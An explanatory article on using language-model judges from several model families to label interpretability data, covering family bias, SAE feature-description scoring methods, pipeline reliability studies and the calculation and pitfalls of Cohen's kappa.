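# Using AI judges from several model families to label data: agreement, kappa and family bias

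## Automated judges, labels and model families

An automated judge is a language model that labels, scores or compares pieces of text in place of a human rater. Researchers use one when they have more items than people can read and no program that can check them, for example to decide whether a summary is faithful to its source, whether a chatbot's answer helped, or whether a reply amounts to a refusal. A judge can process thousands of items in an afternoon, usually for much less than human raters would cost, and can give a written reason for each label. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised the method as "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which found that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another.

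Researchers who study the inside of AI models particularly need this kind of work. The model they study, called the subject model, contains many features, which are directions or units in its internal activity that become active on some inputs and that researchers think represent concepts. One feature might respond to the names of French cities, another to closing brackets in computer code. There are far too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers have another model, the explainer, write a short description of each. A person or a model then has to check whether the descriptions fit.

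In this example, two judges from different developers, Judge A and Judge B, each label the same 1,000 such descriptions. They read each description alongside a sample of texts that activated the feature, and label it "matches" or "does not match". Half of the descriptions come from an explainer in Judge A's model family and half from one in Judge B's. The counts below are illustrative.

| | Judge B: matches | Judge B: does not match | Total |
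|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: matches | 590 | 210 | 800 |
| Judge A: does not match | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

### What a judge receives and returns

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write a judge as a function, J(x, c) = y, where x is the item, c is the criterion and y is a verdict from a fixed set. In the example, x is a description with its sample texts, and y is one of the two labels. The criterion is usually a rubric, a written standard for the judge to apply.

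Changing the rubric changes what a judge measures. The question "Does the description match?" doesn't specify whether a description passes if it covers eight of the ten sample texts, or whether "European cities" matches a feature that responds only to French ones. A tighter rubric might allow "matches" only when the description covers at least nine of the ten texts and is not much broader than they are. *PReMISE* (2026) treats rubrics as measurement specifications and compares sets of them by changing only the rubric text in the judge's prompt.

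An AI judge receives its input and returns its verdict as text, so the prompt must state the allowed answers and their exact form for a program to read the label from the reply. Some replies still won't fit that form. Researchers can ask again, drop the item or count it as a failure, but they should choose before they look at the results, because dropping items changes what the final totals describe in a way that is easy to miss.

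Judges' answers come in three common formats. The simplest is a category, often yes or no. One prompt in *PReMISE* gives the judge a rubric and a user's request, and asks for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether the rubric is relevant to replies to that request. The running example uses this format too. Researchers can also split a long rubric into separate yes/no items, such as "no commas", and collect a verdict on each. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines this approach.

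A judge can instead return a score on a scale. With the prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), the judge writes feedback and then gives a whole number from 0 to 4. With a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it gives a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists 1–3, 1–5 and 1–10 as common ranges. On a 0–4 scale for feature descriptions, 4 might mean "covers every text and little else" and 0 might mean "unrelated".

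Scores keep more information than a yes or no, but one judge may give a 3 where another would give a 2. A researcher who needs a yes or no also has to pick a cut-off, and accepting scores of 2 and above usually passes more descriptions than accepting only 3 and above. Chen and colleagues ask every judge for a graded verdict and apply the cut-off themselves, which lets them compare all the judges on the same terms.

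The remaining format is a choice between two texts, usually with a tie allowed. Given a feature that is active on "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Toulouse", a judge might have to choose between "French cities" and "places in Europe". The judge does not have to use a scale consistently, but the result is only relative, and the better of two descriptions can still be bad. Comparing every pair of ten explainers on one feature takes 45 choices, and comparing every pair of twenty takes 190. The order of the texts can also affect the choice, an effect called position bias, so a careful protocol runs every pair twice with the order swapped. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) extends the format to longer lists, from which the judge selects the best candidates or ranks them all.

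Measuring a judge's accuracy requires gold labels, whatever the format. These are labels that researchers treat as correct, and they can come from a program, a known answer or human raters. A program that counts commas gives very reliable gold labels, but only for things that a program can count. Human raters can label much more but make mistakes, so calling a label "gold" is partly a decision about whose answer to treat as correct. Pombal and colleagues point out that gold labels are typically unavailable, which is why people use judges. Researchers often compromise by collecting gold labels for a sample. For the running example, suppose that experts have labelled all 1,000 descriptions and found that 700 match.

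### What makes models a family

A model family is a set of models from one developer, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Anthropic's Claude, that share a lineage of training data and methods. Members can differ considerably in size and age. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Preference Leakage* that members typically share an architectural blueprint and heavily overlapping data from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) defines a family by descent alone, as a lineage of checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with shared ancestry.

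A researcher who wants a second opinion on Judge A's labels uses a model from another family. A larger model from Judge A's own family was trained on much of the same text with similar methods, so it probably shares some of Judge A's gaps and preferences.

A model's developer is a convenient but sometimes poor proxy for its descent, because developers also train models on one another's output. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on answers written by a strong "teacher" model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. In those cases the teacher and student belong to the same family, but they can also come from different companies. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes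 how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model further.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, shows how much model families can mix through training data. The developers used 3.5 million worked solutions to programming problems from an OpenAI model and 3.7 million mathematics samples, excluding formal proofs, from DeepSeek models. Chat replies came from a GLM model, and examples of fixing software faults came from MiniMax and Qwen models. A judge built on Nemotron 3 Ultra would be labelled an NVIDIA model even though its training data came partly from at least five other families.

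Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which two models can be related. They can be the same model, they can belong to the same family, or one can inherit from the other because developers trained it further from the other model's weights or trained it on the other model's output. Inheritance is hard to trace because most developers do not disclose their training data, and some of it happens without the consent of the teacher model's owner. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's requests included rubric-based grading, which is the task an AI judge performs. A model trained on Claude's grades could plausibly inherit some of Claude's grading tendencies. If the accusation against MiniMax is right, a third model trained on MiniMax's output might also inherit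 some of Claude's traits indirectly.

A model's behaviour does not always match its family label either. Bruckner compared models by their answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number. On this test, a flagship model that one vendor markets as in-house was indistinguishable from an openly available Qwen model. Another model, documented as a descendant of Meta's Llama 3.3, answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama model. Bruckner attributes the second result to heavy later training, which can overwrite the traits a model inherits.

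Model families are separate only to a degree. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some extent, through distillation or similar training data, and they consider how to measure this an open question. Choosing judges from two developers is still sensible because it removes the closest and best-documented ties, though an unknown amount of relatedness remains.

### Reliability, validity, leniency and bias

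Reliability is the extent to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. If Judge A labels the 1,000 descriptions twice and 960 labels come out the same, its agreement with itself is 96%. Judge A and Judge B agree on 780 of the 1,000 labels, and this agreement between raters is also a form of reliability.

Validity is how far a measurement captures what the researcher wants to measure, and high reliability does not guarantee it. A judge that returns "matches" for every description agrees with itself perfectly. It is also right 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 descriptions do match, yet it makes no use of the descriptions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) make the same point in *Reliability without Validity* with a judge that always picks the text in position A, and Chen and colleagues make it with a thermometer stuck at one reading.

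*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises how measurement theory separates two kinds of error in this setting. Random errors, which differ from one run to the next, are a problem of reliability, and systematic errors are a problem of validity. Running a judge five times and taking the majority label will remove some of the random errors, but not an error that the judge makes every time.

Chen and colleagues propose a two-part test for validity. A verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the substance, and change when an edit to the substance changes the correct answer. For the French-cities feature, rewording "names of French cities" as "cities in France" should leave the label at "matches", while changing it to "names of French rivers" should make the label "does not match". A judge that passes only the rewording half may be steady because it is good or because it misses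 the difference between a city and a river.

Leniency is a judge's general tendency to give favourable labels, regardless of who wrote the text. Judge A passed 800 descriptions and Judge B passed 600, compared with 700 matches in the gold labels, so A is lenient and B is strict. This difference probably explains much of their disagreement, since Judge A passed the description and Judge B failed it in 210 of the 220 disputed cases. The two judges may rank the descriptions in much the same order but use different thresholds for passing them.

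A judge can favour particular generators (the models that wrote the text under judgement, here the explainers) without changing its overall leniency. Suppose the gold matches split evenly, with 350 in each explainer's half. If Judge A passes 400 descriptions from each half, it is lenient but even-handed. If it passes 450 from its relative and 350 from the other explainer, the total is still 800, but two equally good explainers now appear to be 20 percentage points apart. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge grades its own output more favourably than the quality warrants, and family bias when it does the same for its relatives' output.

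The words "than its quality warrants" are essential because, without gold labels, a result of 450 against 350 could reflect either family bias or better descriptions by the related model.

A judge that is equally lenient with every explainer can also distort comparisons. If a judge wrongly passes one in three failing descriptions, whoever wrote them, and never fails a good one, an explainer with 350 good descriptions out of 500 gets 400 passes, and an explainer with 200 good ones out of 500 gets 300. This shrinks the true gap of 150 to 100.

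### Three questions for a second judge

Adding Judge B means paying to label every item twice. The benefit depends on which question the researcher is using the labels to answer and on what other records exist.

The table shows that the two judges gave the same label to 780 of the 1,000 descriptions. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because both judges return "matches" more than half the time. The usual way to allow for this is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

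To check whether either judge favours its relatives, the researcher also needs to know which model wrote each description. If Judge A passes 450 descriptions from its relative's half and 350 from the other, while Judge B passes 300 from each, the judges disagree about how the two explainers compare. This disagreement is a useful warning of possible bias, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong. If both judges lean towards the same explainer, the researcher may see no such disagreement.

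Gold labels are needed to check whether the judges are right when they agree. Suppose the experts' labels show that 70 of the 780 agreed verdicts are wrong, because both judges passed 40 descriptions that do not match and failed 30 that do. Different judges can make mistakes on the same items more often than independent judges would. These are called correlated errors, and common training data is one reason to expect them. Researchers often save money by sending only the disputed items to a human, who would here read 220 descriptions and see none of the 70 mistakes.

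## Why interpretability pipelines use judges from more than one family

In the running example, two judges checked finished descriptions. In a real pipeline that check comes last, and models do most of the earlier work. Sometimes one developer's models do all of it. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as OpenAI researchers first set it up. GPT-4 described neurons (single units) inside an older OpenAI model, GPT-2 XL, and then tested the descriptions too.

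Adding a judge from a second family shows how much a result depends on using judges from only one family. How much this helps depends on whether the pipeline can check the judge against something other than a model's output.

### From recorded activity to a score

Most current pipelines work on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train this small network to rebuild a model's internal activity from a limited set of active units, called features, hoping that each will stand for one concept. An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand features, with only a few dozen active on any one token (a word or part of a word). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline for describing features in bulk.

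The pipeline first runs the subject model over a large body of text and records how active each feature is on each token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, but this was too little text to activate about 15% of the 131,000 features in one SAE, so those features could not be described.

For each remaining feature, the pipeline picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each in which the feature was active. It showed them to the explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens emphasised and their activation strengths listed. One feature was active in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal. Describing a million features this way would cost about $200.

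An explainer given only the excerpts where a feature is strongest tends to write a short, exact description that misses the feature's weaker uses. If the excerpts come evenly from the whole range of strengths, the description can become too broad to be useful.

The scorer then receives the description and a new set of texts, without the activity records, and predicts where the feature was active. A program compares the predictions with the records and computes a score.

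### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation is the oldest of the common scores. The scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded activity. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. For example, suppose the French-cities feature was active only on "Lyon" in the six words "The train to Lyon left late". A scorer that predicts activity only on "Lyon" gets 1, whatever strength it predicts, and one that predicts activity only on "train" gets −0.2.

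In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and marks whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Detection costs less to run because the scorer returns one short answer per text, and it is easier because the scorer doesn't have to identify the word where the feature is active.

Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. The pipeline marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. If the description is "names of French cities", a text with "Lyon" marked should pass and the same text with "train" marked should fail. Paulo and colleagues point out that a description can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right tokens but leaves out the context they need. This would probably happen if a feature for "Paris" only in texts about fashion were described as "the word Paris".

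van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use these three scores and a fourth, purity, which reverses the roles. A judge rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, as 0, 1 or 2, and the pipeline drops the uncertain 1s. It then ranks the remaining texts by recorded activity and checks whether the texts that express the concept come first. The measure is average precision: at each text that expresses the concept, take the share of texts so far that express it, then average those shares. If the ranking runs yes, yes, no, yes, no, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and purity is 0.92.

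### A detection score on fourteen texts

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard set of eight evaluations for comparing SAEs, one of which is a version of detection. The test set for each feature has 14 texts: 10 random ones, 2 with the feature's highest activity, and 2 sampled with a preference for higher activity. The program shuffles the texts, and the scorer picks the ones it predicts will activate the feature.

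Suppose the four activating texts mention Lyon, Marseille, Toulouse and Nantes, and the feature is inactive on all ten random texts. Given the description "names of French cities", the scorer picks the first three, misses Nantes, and wrongly picks a random text about Brussels.

| | Scorer: active | Scorer: not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature not active | 1 | 9 | 10 |

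The scorer is right on 12 of 14 texts, so its accuracy is 0.857. Answering "not active" every time would score 0.714, because 10 of the 14 texts are not active. Balanced accuracy allows for this uneven split by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of text. The scorer is right on 3 of the 4 active texts and 9 of the 10 others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.825, compared with 0.5 for always answering "not active".

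The score doesn't show what kind of mistake the description led to. With "European cities", the scorer might find all four activating texts but wrongly add the one about Brussels and another about Vienna, which also scores 12 of 14. The test is also coarse, since a single answer moves the score by 7 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 features per SAE, so much of this noise should average out when they compare whole SAEs. It matters much more for judging a single description.

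One OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, both writes the descriptions and makes the predictions in this test.

### Scores with an answer key and opinions without one

Simulation, detection and fuzzing check the scorer's predictions against recorded activity, so leniency doesn't raise the score. If the scorer labels all 14 texts active, it is right on only 4 of them and scores 0.286. A bias toward explanations written by a model from its own family doesn't by itself raise their scores either, because the scores depend on how well the scorer predicts activity from them.

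Even with an answer key, the result depends on the scorer. A weak scorer can fail even when the description is good, and van der Ben and colleagues note that earlier work found lower detection and fuzzing scores with smaller scorers. But a researcher can still see how often the scorer was wrong. For purity, the activity record supplies the ranking, but the judge decides which texts count as expressing the concept, so a judge that misunderstands the description changes the answers used to mark the feature.

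Many other questions in interpretability have no answer key, such as whether a feature's top examples share a coherent pattern, whether a description is specific enough, or whether it is a plausible account of what the model is doing. Researchers use a judge's answers to these questions as the result, so a judge that calls every description coherent produces a coherence rate of 100%.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relied on such judgements at two stages. The researchers trained Google's Gemma models to describe an SAE feature from its direction inside the model, with no example texts. For training and test data they used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. These needed filtering because few were reliable. When the researchers checked 200 random features by hand, 155 had no coherent pattern in their top examples, and only 23 of the other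 45 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate description.

They therefore had Qwen3-30B rate how consistent the examples were and how specific the description was, each from 1 to 5, and mark which examples matched. They kept a training pair only if both ratings were at least 4 and at least 87.5% of the examples matched. The same model then graded the finished system by judging whether each new description agreed with the Neuronpedia one. The best version's descriptions agreed for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set.

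The grading prompt was lenient in that the judge had to accept a description that was broader or narrower than the reference, so "French cities" and "places in Europe" would presumably count as agreeing. But the judge found that an untrained Gemma model's descriptions agreed with the references for only 1% to 3% of features, so the improvement from training is real by this judge's standard. Meng and colleagues say that agreement with the references does not establish that a description is correct.

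Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, also has no simple answer key. One method is to force a feature to be active while the model writes. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. To score such effects, they generate text with and without the intervention and measure how much more probability the scorer assigns to the feature's description after the altered text than after the unaltered text. The unaltered text is a useful comparison, but the size of the measured effect still depends on the scorer's own probabilities. Researchers who ask a judge whether the steered text shows the intended trait depend on the judge in the same way.

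The main reason to add a judge from another family is that coherence ratings have no answer key. Checking against a key often exposes a scorer's errors, but a coherence judge's errors go unnoticed unless another reader rates the same text. At the scale of these pipelines, that reader is usually another judge.

### Where a shared family can enter

The most obvious overlap, and a very common one, is between the judge and the explainer. It occurs in SAEBench and in *Self-Ablating Transformers: More Interpretability, Less Sparsity* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o mini both to describe neurons and to simulate them. Without an answer key, the judge may favour descriptions written by itself or by a model from the same family. Later sections give measurements of this bias. With a key, there is a subtler risk that the two models share a reading of a phrase that other readers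 don't. An explainer might write "formal text" and a related scorer might take that to mean legal documents, because both learned to use the phrase in the same way. The predictions would be right, but the description would be less informative to everyone else.

Replacing the scorer with one from another family tests this, though a lower score might only mean that the new scorer is weaker. Testing every pairing of two explainers with two scorers is more informative. The detection scores below are illustrative.

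| | Scorer from family A | Scorer from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer from family A | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Explainer from family B | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A researcher who used only family A's scorer would find A's explainer ahead of B's by 0.06, while B's scorer puts it behind by 0.02. Scores average 0.83 for the two pairs in which the explainer and scorer come from the same family and 0.79 for the two mixed pairs, a difference of 0.04. This comparison accounts for one scorer or one explainer being better overall. It doesn't show whether the difference comes from shared vocabulary or something else, and it can't detect a misreading that both families share.

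Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that using one developer's models throughout need not spoil a result. They compared ways of showing activity data to the explainer, and OpenAI models filled every automated role: the subject, the explainers, the simulator, the author of the reference descriptions, and the model that measured similarity to them. Five of the researchers then rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each one. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, they gave the new "summary" format an average of 4.3 and the original format 3.5, and the summary format also had the highest simulation scores. With GPT-4 as explainer, neither the ratings nor the simulation scores differed clearly overall. The human ratings therefore supported the automated results, although there were only five raters and they were judging their own methods.

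**Judge and subject model.** The effect of using a judge from the subject model's family depends on what the subject model contributes. In detection, it contributes records of when its features are active on ordinary text, so the judge has none of the subject's writing to favour. A related scorer might still guess the subject's features more easily because the two models learned from similar data. Paulo and colleagues used a Llama explainer on features from a Llama model and a Gemma model, so their work includes a related pair and an unrelated one.

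Steering is more exposed to family bias because the subject model writes the text that the judge reads. If a Gemma judge calls steered Gemma text fluent and on topic and a Claude judge does not, the claim of success depends on the choice of judge. Agreement between the judges does not rule out other problems. Paulo and colleagues warn that a strong enough intervention can force almost the same output whatever the prompt, which makes its effect trivially easy to describe. Two judges could both correctly report that the text is about reputation when the model is only repeating the word "reputation". Researchers can address this by comparing interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far an intervention shifts the model's next-token predictions.

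The model that judges answers may also have helped write the rubric or test data. This overlap is easy to miss because the earlier work may be finished before anyone thinks about judging. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Qwen3-30B approved both the test features and the examples used to train the Gemma models, then graded answers on those features. If it prefers short descriptions of single words, that preference could have shaped the training data, the test and the grades. Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for a related problem, in which a judge favours models trained on output from itself or a related model.

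A second judge that only regrades the final answers is still limited to what the first judge, Qwen, selected. It may disagree about individual descriptions, but it isn't given the features that Qwen rejected. To test the selection, researchers would have to give the second judge the original pool and compare what it keeps. Even then, both judges would be using the same rubric, and if that rubric gives high scores for the wrong thing, judges that follow it will make the same error.

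Selection can also affect a test that has an answer key. Lee and colleagues used some neurons that had been picked because they scored well under the original OpenAI method, with GPT-4 as explainer. On those neurons, the original format scored slightly higher than the summary format with GPT-4 (0.228 to 0.225). On randomly chosen neurons, it scored slightly lower (0.121 to 0.124). Both gaps are within the margin of error, but Lee and colleagues treat the first as biased because of how the neurons were picked, and that reason would also apply to a larger gap.

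### What happens when the explainer changes

van der Ben and colleagues ran the most direct test of how far these scores depend on the pipeline. In July 2026 they reported results for two subject models of very different sizes, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with the four scores defined above. They varied four parts of the pipeline, one at a time:

- the corpus, or body of text: a general mixture called the Pile, a web collection called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code
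- the draw: five random selections of ten example texts from the feature's hundred most active
- the explainer: Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between features. Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with one explainer and 0.88, 0.72 and 0.5 with another. The ICC is close to 1 because each feature scores about the same with both explainers. If the second explainer's scores are instead 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the average is still 0.7, but the estimated ICC falls below zero. They follow a convention that treats an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and one below 0.5 as poor.

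In the table, each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

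Detection results stayed largely consistent when an OpenAI explainer replaced a Google one. Fuzzing results did not, but the two fuzzing estimates are very uncertain, and their ranges include zero. Fuzzing scores also averaged only 0.52 to 0.56 in this comparison, where 0.5 is chance, so there was probably little real difference between features to measure.

Even with a good ICC, the two explainers produced different lists of top features. On Pythia-160M, the ten features with the highest detection scores under each explainer overlapped about 2.6 times as much as expected by chance, which with roughly 250 features means about one feature in common. Switching explainers would therefore have changed almost all of the ten features someone picked for closer study. This may be partly because each detection test normally had only 20 texts, so many features must have tied or differed by a single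 answer.

Changing the texts reduced reliability more than changing the explainer did for every score except fuzzing. In three of the five draws, one Pythia feature received the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Replacing the explainer can't fix that variation, because the description was already the same. Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, since a feature for assembly code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

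Researchers often use these scores to compare types of SAE. The main finding of van der Ben and colleagues is that the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the estimated variation than the SAE's architecture did, for every score and both models. Architecture accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight cases. The exception was detection on Apertus-8B, where the paper's detailed table gives 15% and its main text 11%. The explainer alone, at 5% to 11%, had a larger estimated share than architecture in the other seven cases. These figures are approximate because the researchers had only two explainers to estimate from and couldn't follow individual features across architectures, since each SAE learns its own.

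The experiment's biggest limitation for comparing model families is that Gemini Flash did all the scoring. It was also one of the two explainers, so the experiment fills only one column of the two-by-two design above. The average scores show no obvious favouritism. On Apertus-8B, GPT-4o mini's descriptions scored slightly higher than Gemini's on all four measures. On Pythia-160M, the differences were about 0.01 or less, and neither explainer scored consistently higher. But GPT-4o mini's descriptions might have deserved a larger lead, and only a second scorer could show whether they did.

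Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which could make the scores look less sensitive to wording than they are. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write them instead. Detection stayed reliable (0.824 before, 0.868 after), but purity fell from 0.650 to 0.459. The ranges for the two purity figures overlap, so the fall could be due to chance. It is also consistent with a judge more readily treating its own paraphrases as equivalent, since purity is the score for which the judge supplies the answers.

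They recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws and reporting the ICC before claiming that one SAE is better than another. Their reporting checklist includes the explainer's name and version but has no entry for the scorer, which they did not vary. Readers would need to know which scorer was used to tell whether it was related to the explainer.

### Flaws that a new judge cannot remove

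Repeating an evaluation under different settings won't expose a flaw they all share. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026, revised December 2026) measured how well a simple rule could do on these tests without seeing the description or even the words of the text. The rule beat the language models on one widely used set.

The set contained 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In texts where the feature was active, the program had marked the tokens with at least 30% of the peak activity. In the other texts, it had marked as many tokens as the average number with any activity, rounded up. The second number is usually larger, so inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive texts, and answered "yes" to any text with a different number, reached a balanced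 accuracy of 0.969. The language models that were given the descriptions reached 0.838.

Because the rule requires that number as an input, Chen also tried another rule that calculates it from the unlabelled texts in a run. In a test whose terms Chen had fixed in advance, this second rule scored 0.902 on 500 new features, while the language models scored 0.844. On a much smaller set of 27 runs from a Gemma model, the comparison was inconclusive.

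Other pipelines contained different clues to the answers. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for GPT-2 small are usually 17 tokens long, and activity peaks on the ninth token in 91% of the active ones. A rule that predicts activity only on that token gets an average simulation score of 0.73. OpenAI's neuron data lists each neuron's five most active texts first, and a rule that picks those five scores 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw that order, so it couldn't have used it. SAEBench shows its texts without marks, so a rule that counts marks can't work there.

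A second judge family would not have uncovered the marking flaw, because the flaw is in the items and every judge receives the same items. The stored runs already came from two families, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scoring 0.864 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scoring 0.812. Both scores look respectable, and neither reveals that counting marks would do better. Van der Ben and colleagues' method would also miss the flaw, as Chen points out, because a giveaway present under every setting adds no variation.

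Neither model seemed to use the number of marks as a giveaway. But Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active text when its centre token was unmarked, while Llama was only 4 points less likely, which could be chance. Gemini's drop may only mean that these unusual texts are harder to judge, though Llama had little trouble with them. Comparing families was useful here, but only because Chen already knew which texts to look at.

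The practical damage may be limited. When Chen rebuilt the items so that active and inactive texts followed the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance (0.499), but Llama's score, 0.861 on the original items in a fresh run, changed by only 0.001. The study shows that a high fuzzing score on the original items is weak evidence that a description is good, but not that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong.

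Chen proposes reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description, and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between features. A scorer that uses the descriptions should beat this rule when they are correct and lose its advantage when they are shuffled. On new texts that Chen cut at random points, so that position provided no clue, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had an average simulation score of 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

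## Cohen's kappa: calculation, meaning and failures

In the running example, Judge A and Judge B gave the same label to 780 of the 1,000 descriptions, a raw agreement of 78%. If they had labelled at random, with Judge A still passing 80% of the descriptions and Judge B 60%, they would have agreed on about 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures agreement beyond the level expected by chance.

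Researchers now commonly use Cohen's kappa to compare two judges, or a judge with human raters. It is easy to misread because its value depends on how common each label is as well as how often the judges agree.

### Calculating kappa

The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Observed agreement, p_o, is the share of items that both judges label the same. Chance agreement, p_e, is the share expected to match if each judge kept its own rates of "yes" and "no" but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is therefore the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when agreement is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

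Suppose two judges decide whether each of 1,000 feature descriptions is specific enough to be useful.

| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: yes | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Judge A: no | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The two judges agree on 850 of the 1,000 descriptions, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. Judge A answers "yes" 50% of the time and Judge B 45%, so by chance both would answer "yes" on 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the descriptions and "no" on 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the sum of these, 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kappa compares the judges only with each other, so this doesn't mean that they are right 70% of the time.

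For the running example, kappa is (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.50. Most of the shortfall from 1 arises because Judge A is more lenient than Judge B. With 800 passes from Judge A and 600 from Judge B, the highest possible kappa was 0.55. A researcher who saw only the 0.50 might replace one of the judges, but tightening Judge A's threshold would probably help more.

### The same agreement with a rare label

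Now suppose the two judges check 1,000 descriptions for something rare, such as a connection to deception. Both answer "yes" for 20 and "no" for 830. Judge A alone answers "yes" for 100, and Judge B alone for 50. Raw agreement is again 0.85, with 150 disagreements.

But Judge A now labels only 12% of items "yes" and Judge B only 7%, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.88 × 0.93 = 0.827. Kappa falls to 0.023 / 0.173, or 0.13.

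This is the prevalence problem. When almost every item gets a "no", the judges would agree on most items by chance. That leaves little room for agreement above chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. One percentage point of lost agreement lowers kappa by 0.02 on the specificity question and by almost 0.06 on the deception question.

A low kappa can be informative even when agreement is high. At least one of the two judges flagged 170 descriptions as being about deception, but both flagged only 20 of them, so someone studying deception features would get a very different list from each judge. The physician Alvan Feinstein and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti called high agreement with low kappa a paradox in 1990, and researchers often cite them when explaining away a low value.

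Differences in prevalence make it hard to compare kappas from different datasets. If two judges each label 90% of the true "yes" items and 90% of the true "no" items correctly, and make their mistakes independently, they agree 82% of the time however common the "yes" items are. But their kappa is 0.64 if half the items are "yes" and 0.25 if 5% are. A researcher who saw those two values might conclude that the judges had become worse at the task, when only the mix of items had changed.

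If one rater gives every item the same label, kappa is 0 however often the raters agree, or undefined if the other rater also gives every item that label. This happened in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), which tested whether language models write sound prediction code for settings such as child welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 judged, among other things, whether each model's explanation accurately described its own code. On 105 responses from newer models, the judge and one of the researchers agreed 102 times, but kappa was 0.000 because the judge called every explanation accurate, including three that the researcher found inaccurate. On whether the code used an acceptable procedure, they agreed 104 times, and kappa was 0.947.

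Those kappas are surprisingly far apart for a difference of two matching labels. However, the judge's 102 matches were no evidence that it could recognise an inaccurate explanation, and its three misses don't show that it never could. Zhang and Coston considered the label counts and the kinds of disagreement as well as kappa, and kept the judge.

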